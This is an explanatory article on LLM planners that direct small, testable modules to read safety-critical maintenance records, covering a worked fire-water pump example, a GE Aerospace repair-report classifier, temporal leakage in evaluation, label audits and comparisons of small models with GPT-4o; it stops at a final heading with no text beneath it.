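# General language models that direct small specialised models in safety-critical text processing

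## How a general language model and small text models divide the work

Text processing is safety-critical when a misread document can lead to an injury or to the failure of equipment that people depend on. A common example is the processing of maintenance records, which mechanics and operators write after inspecting or repairing an aircraft, a pump or a power station. Other people later search these records to decide what to inspect next and whether a fault is spreading through a fleet. If a program files a cracked bracket under "routine wear", they may not check for the same crack elsewhere. *MaintNet* (Akhbardeh, Desell and Zampieri, 2020), which presents a library of language resources for such records, lists accident prevention, efficiency and cost among the reasons for analysing them.

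One way to process these records is to split the work between a large language model (LLM) and smaller programs. The LLM, which is trained on vast amounts of general text and follows written instructions, plans the work and assembles the results. The smaller programs read the text, each doing one narrow job on one kind of text. An authorised person then accepts or corrects the results. This division is meant to provide the LLM's flexibility without relying on it to read every line correctly, since engineers can test a narrow program thoroughly before anyone uses it.

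### Why ordinary language tools fail on maintenance text

A work order is the record of one maintenance job, usually a sentence or two of free text plus a few coded fields for the asset, the date and the type of failure. In *Technical Language Processing*, Brundage, Sexton and colleagues (2020) complained that industry was reading such text with tools designed for non-technical language, and that these tools lacked verification, validation and the trust of staff. The coded fields are little help, because Brundage and colleagues describe them as inconsistent, incomplete, incorrect or missing across industry. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, Zhou and Patel (2026) found that IBM's work orders for 11 chillers had no proper failure labels. Before any analysis, they had to draw up a list of 137 failure and maintenance codes, using an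 LLM and an ISO standard as a starting point.

A 2023 tutorial from the PHM Society, a society for equipment prognostics and health management, shows how a standard text pipeline damages a phrase like "leakage in the CO2 vlv". Such pipelines usually delete very common words, which may include "not", and deleting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. They also strip out unusual characters, which may remove a technical abbreviation, and they may fail to connect "vlv" with "valve". The tutorial's last example, "Pmp-01 Work Request per proc 343", is harder because it makes no sense to anyone who does not know procedure 343. A current LLM easily expands "vlv" but, like the older tools, has no access to procedure 343 unless someone supplies the document. Local nicknames for machines raise the same problem. *Technical Language Supervision for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis in Process Industry*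 (2021) describes technical language as dense with key words and with abbreviations that a model has never seen defined, and as far scarcer than ordinary prose, which leaves models little text to learn from.

Brundage and colleagues called the remedy technical language processing, which means adapting language tools to terse engineering text and keeping domain experts in the process. An analyst starts from the decision that the text is meant to support, uses general tools where they fit, and works with an expert on dictionaries and categories for the rest. *Adapting natural language processing for technical text* (Dima, Lukens and colleagues, 2021) sets out the risks of skipping that adaptation. The tools have changed since 2020, but the recent system for industrial work orders described in *Plant Memory* (2026) still follows the same principle. Its rules contain the plant-specific knowledge,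 and people remain responsible for deciding what counts as true.

### The planner, the modules and their errors

The LLM planner is a general LLM that splits a task into steps, chooses which module to call for each step and combines the results. The workflow is the set of steps, calls and checks that a record passes through. A specialised model is a small model or rule set for one narrow task on one kind of text, such as naming the failed component in pump records. It counts as a verifiable module if it has fixed inputs and outputs, so that engineers can measure its error rate and check its individual answers. Engineers could measure an LLM in the same way if they held it to one fixed question, so a module does not have to be small to be verifiable. A planner that picks its own steps is harder to test because its task changes from record to record.

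Measuring an error rate takes some care when the dangerous cases are rare. Suppose that experts have labelled 100 work orders, 10 as "crack" and 90 as "wear", and that a module then labels the same records:

| Experts' label | Module answers "crack" | Module answers "wear" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crack (10 records) | 4 | 6 |
| Wear (90 records) | 2 | 88 |

The module is right in 92 of 100 cases. Precision is the share of its "crack" answers that are correct, 4 out of 6, or 67%. Recall is the share of real cracks that it finds, 4 out of 10, or 40%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.67 × 0.40 / (0.67 + 0.40), or 0.50. For "wear", the F1 score is 0.96. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, here 0.73, so the 10 cracks count as much as the 90 cases of wear. A module that answered "wear" every time would still be 90% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be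 0.47. Macro-F1 still gives a false alarm and a missed crack similar weight, so if missed cracks are the main concern, recall for that class has to be checked separately.

A pooled average can hide a poor result on one field. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *ARID*, built a work-order reader that runs offline on a small embedded computer and fills in four fields: component, failure mode, symptom and maintenance action. Their main measure, token-F1, pools the words from all four fields into one score. When they trained a version on only 100 records, the pooled score was 81.2%, but the action field scored 26.9%.

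### What "verifiable" can mean

People call a module verifiable because somebody has measured its error rate, because a program or person can check each output, or because its internal rule is readable. A module can have one of these properties without the others.

ARID shows that correctly formatted output can still contain many errors. The software blocks any word fragment that would break the required format, so the output is almost always a well-formed record. On 300 hand-labelled aviation records, the full version reached a token-F1 of 84.8%. Chen and Kuo then ran it, without retraining, on text about ground equipment and facilities from the MaintNet collection. The score fell to 46.4% overall and to 12.6% for the symptom field. At least 99.8% of the outputs still passed the parser, so a maintenance database that checked only the format would have accepted nearly all of them, including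 those with wrong symptoms.

A readable rule can be just as misleading. Anyone can understand "if the text contains 'leak', record a leak", but the rule is wrong for every record that reads "no leak found", and its error rate may never have been measured. Engineers can measure a neural classifier's error rate precisely, but its millions of numerical weights offer no readable reason for a particular answer. If that answer is "seal", a rule can check little beyond whether "seal" is on the list of permitted components. Requiring a module to quote the words it relied on helps somewhat, because a text search can then confirm that the words are in the record, though not that they justify the label.

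### One work order from plan to sign-off

A hypothetical work order for a fire-water pump at a chemical plant reads "FWP-2 DE seal wpg agn, nipped up gland, no crk fnd, RTS". A colleague of the writer would understand this as "fire-water pump 2, drive-end seal weeping again, tightened the gland, no crack found, returned to service". The failure code field is empty.

The planner receives the text and a list of the available modules. It returns a plan to expand the abbreviations and then name the component, the failure mode and the action. The system stores the original text unchanged, together with the plan and the version of the LLM that produced it.

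Next the system calls the modules. A site dictionary expands the abbreviations. The failure-mode module returns "leak" with a score of 0.97, and the component module returns "mechanical seal" with a score of 0.58. For each call, the system stores the input, output, score and module version.

The system then runs deterministic checks, which are fixed rules that always give the same verdict on the same input. One check confirms that no module has recorded a crack, because "no" comes before "crack" in the text. Another looks up the pump in the asset register and finds that it has no mechanical seal. Its shaft instead runs through packing, a soft material that a gland compresses. The component answer therefore fails, and the system stores the rule, its version and the verdict.

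To refine the answer, the planner calls the component module again with the pump's actual parts list as the only permitted answers. The module then returns "gland packing" with a score of 0.91, and the system keeps both answers. If the score had stayed below a threshold that engineers set beforehand, the module would have declined to answer and passed the record to a person (abstention). The design does not let the planner write "gland packing" itself, though it easily could, because the entry would then not come from a tested module.

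The planner then searches earlier work orders for context, finds two more leaks at the same end of the same pump within six weeks, and drafts a note saying that tightening the gland has not been a lasting fix. Each statement in the note keeps its provenance, a stored link to the words, source and method behind it. If "mechanical seal" had been accepted, this leak would have been filed separately from the other two, and the pattern would have been easy to miss.

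Finally, a maintenance engineer sees the original text, the proposed codes, the failed check and the note. The engineer corrects or accepts them and decides whether to open the pump. This step is the sign-off, in which an authorised person takes responsibility for the record. The legal obligations this creates for that person depend on the industry. The system stores the engineer's name, the time, the accepted version and every edit.

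Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, describe a general version of the middle of this process. A small model answers first, and its answer stands if its uncertainty is low enough and a validator accepts it. Otherwise a second small model attempts a repair, and if that also fails, the system turns to an LLM. In their sketch the LLM must follow the same output format, but the system does not apply the validator or the uncertainty threshold to its answer. For safety-sensitive actions they add a second verification or human approval, and a maintenance system would need one of these for the LLM's answer. Their survey's table of reliability figures for such set-ups is illustrative, and readers are meant to replace the numbers with their own.

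### Where the design came from

The idea slightly predates ChatGPT. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) at AI21 Labs placed a router in front of a set of "expert" modules. Some were neural networks and others were ordinary programs, such as a calculator or a database query. Text that suited no module went to the general LLM. Developers could add a module without affecting the others, and knowing which module produced an answer gave some justification for it, such as that a calculator had computed a sum.

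Karpas and colleagues tested how well a language model passes arithmetic problems to a calculator. The calculator made no mistakes, so every error came from the numbers and operations that the model passed to it. After training on one-digit additions alone, the model passed the right numbers for additions of up to nine digits every time. But when they trained it on sums written in digits and tested it on sums written in words, accuracy dropped to 15.6%. Even an accurate module is no use if the planner passes it the wrong pump, which is a risk in maintenance text because the same thing can be written in many ways.

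*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song et al., 2023) replaced the trained router with ChatGPT and let it call models from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing them. The LLM first plans the work by turning a request into a list of tasks and noting which tasks need the output of others. It then picks a model for each task from short written descriptions. The software runs the chosen models, and the LLM writes up the results. On a small set of complex requests that experts had planned by hand, GPT-4 got the plan right for 41% of those that needed a chain of steps. That figure is now out of date, but the selection method is a more serious problem for safety-critical use, because the system shortlisted models by number of downloads, which is not evidence of how accurately a model processes pump records.

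In the NVIDIA paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue for using small models inside such systems. They observe that an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools, uses only a small part of what an LLM can do. It repeats a few narrow jobs and needs answers in one strict format. They argue that a small model with some extra training can do this. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They would keep LLMs for open conversation and general reasoning. After looking at three open-source agents, they estimate that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the LLM calls, but they did not test this by replacing any.

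Belcak and colleagues discuss the main objection, that a larger model of the same generation understands language better however narrow the task. They reply that extra training closes the gap and that agents break work into pieces too simple for the difference to matter. Whether "seal wpg agn" is a simple piece depends on how much of a site's own text the small model has seen. As a rule of thumb, Belcak and colleagues suggest extra training on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Chen and Kuo had 2,326 unlabelled aviation records and kept the 716 on which two LLMs agreed about at least three of the four fields. A model trained on those 716 alone scored 84.7% on similar text. The full version, which was also trained on 99 synthetic records, scored barely higher on similar text and fell to 46.4% when the vocabulary changed.

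Two proposals from 2025 apply the idea to maintenance. *Towards Next-Generation Intelligent Maintenance* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentosa_LLM, a framework with layers for equipment, data, models, applications, and decisions and interaction. Its LLM can direct small models, help to train or explain them, or draw facts and calculations from them. The tests used sensor readings, so they do not show how well the framework would read work orders. In a telecom equipment room, the average error of a small temperature model fell from 0.453 to 0.300 after an LLM enriched its training data and corrected its predictions. A single case at a battery plant comes closer to the planner design. A small model raised an alert, the LLM narrowed it down to one cell, and a physical inspection confirmed a 3 mm hole in that cell's separator.

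*Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (Harbola and Purwar, 2025) describes a system with three layers, which detect a fault, retrieve guidance from manuals and the web, and prescribe a repair. Experts can review critical or low-confidence cases. The detection layer converts bearing vibration frequencies into text and has an LLM diagnose the fault, although one would expect a verifiable module there. Harbola and Purwar also found that small language models wrote weaker repair advice, which was more cautious and more general. This finding counts somewhat against Belcak and colleagues, but the grader was itself an LLM and its criteria rewarded depth and specific actions. The finding also concerns writing advice, which is a broader task than reading a field.

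In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) reverse the arrangement by training a model of 8 billion parameters to direct larger ones, including GPT-5. They rewarded it for correct final answers, low cost, speed and respecting the user's choice of tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many disciplines, it scored 37.1% against 35.1% for GPT-5, at well under half the cost. Exam questions differ greatly from work orders, but the finding that models favour certain others when they have only a written instruction to delegate applies to both. GPT-5 mostly called GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family, while the small Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5. In the results that accompany NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems*, GPT-5's exam score fell from 35.1% to 21.2% when it could call other models as well as basic tools, while Claude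 Opus 4.1's rose from 19.8% to 34.6%. A good model is therefore not necessarily good at planning, and its choice of modules needs to be tested separately.

### Fixed workflows and workflows that the planner composes

In the pump example the planner drew up the plan, but engineers could have written the same steps in advance. *ORCHESTRA* (Bellver-Soler, Ramos-Varela and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as a spectrum. At one end an LLM decides which tools to call and in what order, and at the other developers set the sequence beforehand, perhaps with a few branches. A fixed sequence sometimes does unnecessary work, but the LLM can't leave out a step, and developers can test each stage alone and trace a bad output to the stage that produced it.

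*A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns news into podcasts and files the result on the code-sharing site GitHub. At first an LLM did the filing through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an LLM to call outside tools and read outside data. The LLM chose tools ambiguously, filled in their parameters inconsistently and failed in ways that the team could not reproduce. Rewriting the instructions did not solve these problems, but switching to a more fixed design, with a direct function for that one job, did. The paper recommends plain code for any step that needs no reasoning about language. Looking up a pump in an asset register is such a step.

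The reason to let the planner compose the workflow is that people ask questions nobody foresaw. An engineer may want to know which alerts tend to precede repairs on one chiller, and next week something different. Zhou and Patel's planner writes a short program for each question, using prepared functions that retrieve and analyse work orders. It completed 72% of 36 tasks with one model and 56% with another, without a round of review and retry. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, and a current planner would probably do better. Many of the failures were programming errors, such as broken syntax and undefined variables, which at least tend to stop the program visibly.

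In a further, more worrying test, Zhou and Patel removed the prepared analysis functions and left the planner to work out the methods itself. It could still filter and summarise work orders. When asked to group related jobs, it invented output until they gave it more detailed rules, and it never predicted future work orders reliably. Letting the planner choose the order of the steps did less damage here than letting it choose the methods, which is a reason to keep tested modules even with a planner that has a lot of freedom.

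Bellver-Soler and colleagues combine the two approaches in a museum guide. Every request passes through the same safety checks before and after the LLM answers, and the LLM chooses its own tools only while answering. For the fire-water pump, the same arrangement would run the register lookup and the check for "no crack" on every record, whether or not the planner asked for them. The planner would still decide which earlier work orders to search.

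## A small classifier for aircraft repair reports at GE Aerospace

A planner that chooses which earlier records to search also determines what text the modules read. *The record is part of the task* (Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of text matters for one small classifier at GE Aerospace, which makes and repairs aircraft equipment. The classifier reads a single report about a faulty cockpit display and names the parts that the workshop replaced. The study doesn't include an LLM planner, so it provides evidence about only one module.

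It extends earlier work on the same kind of record. Mayhew, Ihshaish and colleagues (2023), in *Maintenance automation using deep learning methods*, classified short fault descriptions by repair engineers. Several models averaged an F1 score of about 95% on a two-class task, and the best model reached 95.2% on a four-class task. The researchers then read the misclassified descriptions and attributed only 12% of the errors to the model. They found that in many of the other cases the engineer had made an error or left out relevant information. Counting only the errors attributed to the model, 12% of the 4.8% misclassified, gave an "effective accuracy" of about 99.4%.

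Those figures cover only text written by people who repair the equipment. Before a unit reaches the workshop, the customer's text is the only information available for deciding which parts to order. The 2026 study compares the two kinds of text. The components are non-critical, so a wrong answer would presumably waste time and spare parts more often than it would endanger a flight.

### The repair events and their labels

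Three texts describe a returned display and its repair. The customer describes the fault, for example "Display blanks intermittently in flight". A technician diagnoses the unit and writes something like "Fault isolated to processor assembly; key panel checked serviceable". During or after the repair, a technician adds "Replaced processor assembly". Ihshaish and colleagues made up these examples because GE's records are confidential.

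The data cover one family of displays with more than 10,000 units in service. The researchers used 4,633 of the 5,792 repair events for training and held out 1,159 for testing. The classifier assigns each event to one of four classes: the workshop replaced the processor assembly (43.0% of events), the processor and the key panel (34.7%), nothing (15.7%) or the key panel alone (6.7%). The researchers left out another 599 events from an earlier version of the display, whose different processor assembly made two of the classes ambiguous.

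The correct answers come from parts transactions, which record the assemblies the workshop used for each return, so nobody had to read the reports to produce them. This is unusual and valuable because in many text collections a person assigns the label after reading the text, and a model can score well by picking up that person's wording. Parts transactions don't always identify the fault correctly, because technicians sometimes replace a sound part along with a faulty one, and an intermittent fault may not show up in the workshop's tests. The module therefore predicts what the workshop replaced, which is the right target for ordering spares but only an approximate one for finding out what failed.

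### How the classifier reads a report

The software first converts the text to lower case, strips the punctuation and splits it into words. Unlike the pipelines that the PHM Society's tutorial warned about, it keeps all common words, including "not".

Each word then becomes a list of 300 numbers, called a word vector. The vectors come from Avi2Vec, which the team had trained on aviation manuals, standards and other documents together with a copy of Wikipedia. Avi2Vec was trained to predict a word from its neighbours, so words that occur in similar surroundings have similar vectors. The vectors stay fixed while the classifier learns. Any word that Avi2Vec lacks gets the same fallback vector, so the classifier cannot distinguish between two unfamiliar part codes. In the repair-action texts, 13.9% of test records contain at least one word that Avi2Vec lacks, compared with 65.9% for GloVe, a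 standard general-purpose set of vectors.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the word vectors in order and keeps a running summary of the text. At each word, learned "gates" control how much of the old summary it keeps and how much of the new word it adds. The GE classifier is bidirectional (a BiLSTM), so a second network processes the text from the last word to the first. A final layer turns the results into a probability for each of the four classes, and the classifier picks the most probable one. Word order matters because "processor faulty, key panel serviceable" and "key panel faulty, processor serviceable" contain the same words, so a model that averages the word vectors would treat them identically.

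The 2026 study used an LSTM, a type of network that dates from the 1990s, partly because GE's security rules prevented the team from bringing any pretrained language model into the company's computing environment. The team also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, from scratch on the GE data. It scored 0.908 on the repair-action text, compared with 0.910 for the BiLSTM. The study includes no comparison of either model with an LLM.

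### One classifier design, three scores

Ihshaish and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of the three texts, using the same events, labels and design. They repeated each training run three times and averaged the scores on the held-out events.

| Record | When it exists | Average length | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer report | Before the workshop opens the unit | 50 characters | 0.327 |
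| Technician report | After diagnosis | 108 characters | 0.783 |
| Repair action | During or after the repair | 215 characters | 0.910 |

A program that always gave the most common answer would score 0.150, so the customer reports contain some useful information. They contain almost none about the rarest class, the key panel, for which the F1 score is 0.07 on customer text, 0.62 on technician text and 0.91 on repair actions.

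The gap in scores between the customer and technician reports is 0.456. The largest gain from changing the model was 0.092, from using a BiLSTM instead of averaging the word vectors. Replacing GloVe with Avi2Vec added 0.049. The researchers measured both gains on the repair-action text, where high scores leave less room for improvement, so the comparison somewhat favours their conclusion. But the choice of model does not seem to matter much more on customer text, where three simple classifiers based on word frequencies scored between 0.295 and 0.386, and the best of them beat the BiLSTM. A current LLM might get more out of 50 characters than any of these models did, but it could not extract a diagnosis that nobody had made when the customer report was written.

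The 0.456 difference cannot be attributed to the diagnosis alone, because technicians also write at greater length than customers and with a smaller vocabulary, and the study cannot separate these effects. It also does not show how much GE would gain from a better customer form, which nobody has tried. Part of the further 0.127 between the technician's report and the repair action arises because the later text often states the answer outright. When the team masked a list of words that name the outcome, the score on repair actions fell from 0.910 to 0.872.

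In an earlier round of tests, the classifier scored 0.937 with the repair action alone, which was the most informative of the three texts, but slightly less, 0.925, when all three were joined.

Two public collections show smaller differences. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from aviation workers, and an analyst assigns each report a primary problem and writes a short synopsis. Ihshaish and colleagues trained models on 89,194 reports to decide whether the primary problem was the aircraft or something else. The BiLSTM scored 0.875 on the reporter's narrative and 0.890 on the synopsis, although a typical synopsis is about a tenth as long. This small gain is hard to interpret because the same analyst produced both the synopsis and the label. A word-frequency classifier scored 0.882 on both texts, better than the BiLSTM on narratives but worse on synopses. A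 team that chose its model using one type of text could therefore choose the worse model for the other, but the difference in score would be small.

The other collection holds 16,626 vehicle recalls from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sorts them by component. The manufacturer's report has separate fields for the defect, its consequence and the remedy. With the BiLSTM, the defect summary scored 0.115 higher than the consequence field and 0.148 higher than the remedy field. All three fields belong to the same report, so timing does not explain the difference, though it may at GE. A more likely reason is that manufacturers describe what broke in the defect summary. The defect summary also scored highest when the researchers trained on recalls up to 2021 and tested on later ones.

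The size of the GE gap may be particular to GE, because it comes from only one family of displays, two assemblies and about a dozen technicians. GE also funded the research and employs two of its authors. Outsiders can't check the result because the data are proprietary.

### Which records exist when someone has to decide

The technician's report gives much better predictions than the customer's, but it is no use for ordering parts before the display arrives. Ihshaish and colleagues turn this into a rule. If a decision falls at time τ, and the system has permission to read a set of records P, then the records it may use are

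A(τ) = { v : τ_v ≤ τ and v ∈ P },

where τ_v is the time at which record v came into existence. For the display, A contains only the customer report when the workshop orders parts in advance. After diagnosis it also contains the technician's report, and after the repair it contains all three, provided that the system may read them. A test is valid for a decision only if every text it uses belongs to A at that moment. The rule applies in the same way whether engineers chose the text beforehand or a program retrieves it during the test.

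A planner can easily break this rule without anyone noticing. Suppose engineers test one on last year's repairs and ask it, for each display, which assembly to order before the unit arrives. The archive files all three texts under the same return number, so when the planner searches that number for context, it finds "Replaced processor assembly" and passes it to the module trained on repair actions. The test score is about 0.91. In service, the same search finds only the customer report, because the repair has not happened yet. A module trained on customer reports would score about 0.33, and this one might do worse, since it has never seen customer text. If the planner had found the later text for only some of the displays, the test score would fall somewhere in between and would not be an accurate measure of performance in either situation. The log would show nothing unusual in either case,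 because every call succeeded and every answer can be traced to a genuine record.

Part of the NASA data indicates how much a module's performance can drop on the wrong kind of text. Some events have a second report by another person. Models trained on first reports lost between 0.165 and 0.187 macro-F1 when tested on second reports. Most of the loss came from very short second reports, and it nearly disappeared when the two reports were similar in length. A module's measured error rate therefore applies to the kind of record it was measured on, and a planner's list of modules should state which kind that is.

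The rule can be enforced using the creation and decision dates that maintenance systems already store, but experience with hospital records suggests that such dates are less dependable than they look. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used only the diagnostic codes from a hospital stay to predict which patients would die. Their model reached an AUROC of 0.976, meaning that it ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor 97.6% of the time. However, hospitals finalise these codes after discharge, and the strongest predictors included "cardiac arrest" and "brain death". Of 92 published models that predicted events within a hospital stay, 37 had used such codes. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to use the time at which the system stored each item, because other timestamps may show when something happened rather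 than when the information became available.

Even a correct creation date does not help if someone changes the text later. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes and restricted Google to pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major later information. One page about missile launches dated from 2017, but its owners had kept updating it through 2023. The researchers then had a language model forecast the outcomes of 93 questions for which at least one page gave the answer away. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities. Lower is better, and always guessing 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages at all, and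 0.108 with only the pages that gave the answer away or strongly hinted at it.

Maintenance records have the same weakness. An engineer may correct a failure code weeks after closing a work order, but the work order keeps its old date. The asset register has this weakness too, though less obviously. In the fire-water pump example, the system looked up the pump's parts to check the module's answer. If engineers replayed that work order a year later against the current register, the parts list might already include parts fitted in the repair. A fair test needs the register as it stood on the original day. It may also need the planner's memory from that day, since *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) warns that stored queries, caches and user profiles can carry later information into a search even when the documents are frozen.

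The medical study *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* is an example of careful replay. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 300 hospital and benchmark cases as sequences of decisions and gave each AI system only the evidence available at each point. For the hospital records, which came from one Chinese cardiology department, a model split the text into events and attached to each a verbatim quotation and the day the information could first have been known. If that day was uncertain, the software released the event on the latest plausible day, so that a mistake would withhold information instead of revealing it too early. The software never showed the systems the doctors' own assessments. The final diagnosis was a poor guide to the safety of earlier decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of the cardiology cases, but in 35.2% of those it had made an earlier decision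 that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Like this method, a replay of old repairs would have no result to return if the planner asked for an inspection that nobody carried out at the time.

### Wrong labels and what an audit of errors can show

Even with the right records, a test score depends on whether the labels are correct. GE maintenance engineers and an academic colleague reviewed all 168 mistakes that a classifier had made on technician reports in an earlier test set of 1,279 records. They attributed 126 of the mistakes to a conflict between the report and the parts transaction. In one of these, the technician traced a blank display to the processor card and also noted a damaged key panel. The classifier predicted that the workshop had replaced both, but the transaction listed only the key panel. In 61 of the 126, the report named a faulty part but the workshop had issued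 no replacement for it.

Another 35 were plain model errors. In one report, a key panel had failed its tests, but the model classified the repair as one in which the workshop had replaced nothing. The last seven involved faults that none of the four classes covers, such as a unit that needed a new power-supply card. The classifier cannot output "none of these", so it gave wrong answers that a deterministic check against the list of permitted answers would have passed.

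Accepting this audit's findings and no longer counting the 126 conflicts as mistakes would raise accuracy from 86.9% to 96.7%. The 99.4% in the 2023 study relies on this kind of correction, but there are good reasons not to make it. The reviewers saw the model's prediction alongside the report and the transaction, so the prediction may have swayed them. The team did not record how often reviewers agreed with one another. Most importantly, the reviewers checked only the mistakes, so their review could only raise the score. Some labels may also be wrong among the 1,111 records where the model's prediction matched the transaction, for instance where a technician blamed the processor, the workshop replaced it and the real fault was a loose connector.

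Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution or discrepancy analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on its problems, and the systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a related problem with job adverts that a language model had labelled as remote or not. Checking only the adverts labelled "remote" finds the false alarms but none of the misses, and the misses can be many times more numerous.

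The audit gives reason to distrust the labels where the model appears to be wrong. This is expected with a fairly good model, because the fewer mistakes it makes, the larger the share of its conflicts with the labels that comes from bad labels. OpenAI reported a similar problem with a well-known programming benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, which were ones that models often failed, had flawed tests. To estimate how many labels are wrong overall, GE would need reviewers who can't see the prediction and a sample that includes the model's correct answers. Ihshaish and colleagues propose such an audit but have not carried it out.

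### Disagreement between records as a signal for review

The conflicts are useful whichever side is right. If a report names a faulty part but no such part was issued, the stock entry may be missing, the technician may have made the repair without a new part, or the display may have gone back to the airline still faulty. Someone should probably check. A planner could find these cases after each repair by comparing the module's reading of the technician's report with the transaction, and show both to the engineer before sign-off.

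Ihshaish and colleagues tested a version of this idea on the NASA reports, with one model reading the narrative and another the synopsis. The two models agreed on 88.7% of the held-out reports, and their shared answer was right 93.1% of the time. On the other 11.3%, even the better model was close to guessing. The researchers also compared two ways of choosing which reports a person should check first. If the person had time to check 11% of the reports, starting with those on which the models disagreed would catch about 44% of the synopsis model's errors, compared with about 38% when starting with those on which that model was least confident. Checking disagreements first caught more errors at every share of reports checked from 1% to 30%.

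This leaves more than half of the errors in reports that nobody would check, mostly because both models gave the same wrong answer. Neither ranking guarantees a limit on how many errors remain, which requires other methods. The test set also contained equal numbers of aircraft and other problems, unlike real reports, so the models could disagree on a quite different share of reports in service. Because the synopsis exists only after an analyst has processed the report, the method can help check finished coding but not decide which new reports to read first.

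Disagreement between models would also be a poor warning sign for some pairs of records. At GE, a model that reads customer reports would often disagree with one that reads technician reports because the customer did not know the cause, and a planner that sent every such case to an engineer would waste a lot of time. Unfamiliar words were no better as a warning sign. About 38% of technician reports contained a word missing from the GloVe vectors, but only 21% of the audited mistakes did.

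## Compact models and general LLMs on aviation maintenance text

GE's security rules prevented Ihshaish and colleagues from using pretrained language models, so their study cannot show whether a general LLM could have replaced their small classifier. A company without such rules could give an LLM each record, the list of permitted answers and a few worked examples instead of building a classifier.

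### The case for using one general LLM

A specialised model has to learn from labelled records, and few sites have many. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) describes an LLM workflow that labels maintenance logs without task-specific training. Its developers still had to revise prompts, prepare a list of categories, design the output format and assess the results. But a team that builds a small model has to do much of the same work and also label training records.

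Small models can also fail when the vocabulary changes, as ARID, a model for reading work orders, did on text about other equipment. An LLM's training data includes the shorthand of many trades, so its accuracy should drop less.

Another argument is that splitting a record among modules separates facts that belong together. In the wind-turbine workflow, a wrong label for the turbine system can remove the right options from a later step. An LLM that reads the whole record at once could weigh possible systems together with the failure modes and actions that fit each one.

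The need for testing does not rule out an LLM either. Engineers could accept every argument for verifiable modules and still use the same LLM in each one, with one fixed question per module.

Some medical results support this view. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of work on breast cancer pathology reports, cites an evaluation in which versions of GPT-4 reached 96.1% accuracy without any examples, compared with 95.4% for human annotators and 75.0% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026), three general models without extra training extracted measurements from heart examination reports better than hand-written text patterns did.

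### Predicting the repair from the fault

The most direct comparison on aviation maintenance text is *Predicting Maintenance Actions from Historical Logs using Domain-Specific LLMs*, which Kumar, Farahat and Gupta of Hitachi America presented at the PHM Society's 2025 conference. They used 6,169 log entries from the University of North Dakota's aviation programme, which are part of the MaintNet collection. Each entry pairs a problem, such as "#2 & #4 cyl rocker cover gasket are leaking", with the action the mechanic took. The model reads the problem and writes the action as free text.

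The researchers kept the 2,859 problems with one recorded action and left out 736 with between 2 and 19. This simplified the scoring, but it removed the problems for which mechanics had chosen different repairs.

They compared GPT-4o, an LLM from 2024, with six open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, first without examples and then with five examples in the prompt. They also fine-tuned (further trained) three of the small models on between 10% and 90% of the pairs from the log, and tested each model on the rest. The table shows GPT-4o and the best small model, Google's Gemma-3-4B.

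| Model | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | Cosine similarity | BERTScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.323 | 0.051 | 0.587 | 0.871 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 0.353 | 0.060 | 0.595 | 0.877 |
| Gemma, no examples | 0.353 | 0.045 | 0.562 | 0.866 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned on 10% | 0.395 | 0.053 | 0.586 | 0.874 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned on 90% | 0.405 | 0.078 | 0.616 | 0.886 |

All four scores compare the model's text with the mechanic's, and higher is better. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the two share, and BLEU also counts shared phrases. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts, and BERTScore compares representations of their individual words.

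With about 290 pairs for fine-tuning, Gemma's output shared more words with the log than GPT-4o's did with five examples, but it scored lower on the other three measures. With 90% of the pairs, Gemma led on all four measures. The comparison somewhat favours Gemma because the researchers did not fine-tune GPT-4o and scored it on all 2,859 problems instead of just the held-out ones. Many MaintNet entries are also repetitive, so a held-out problem may be nearly identical to one that Gemma had trained on.

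The other two fine-tuned models did less well. Llama-3.2-3B beat GPT-4o given five examples on word overlap but trailed it on the other measures. Phi-4-mini scored lower after fine-tuning than it had with five examples and no fine-tuning (0.042 against 0.057 on BLEU, for instance), so better prompting would have been more effective for that model and taken fewer resources.

### When a wrong action reads like the right one

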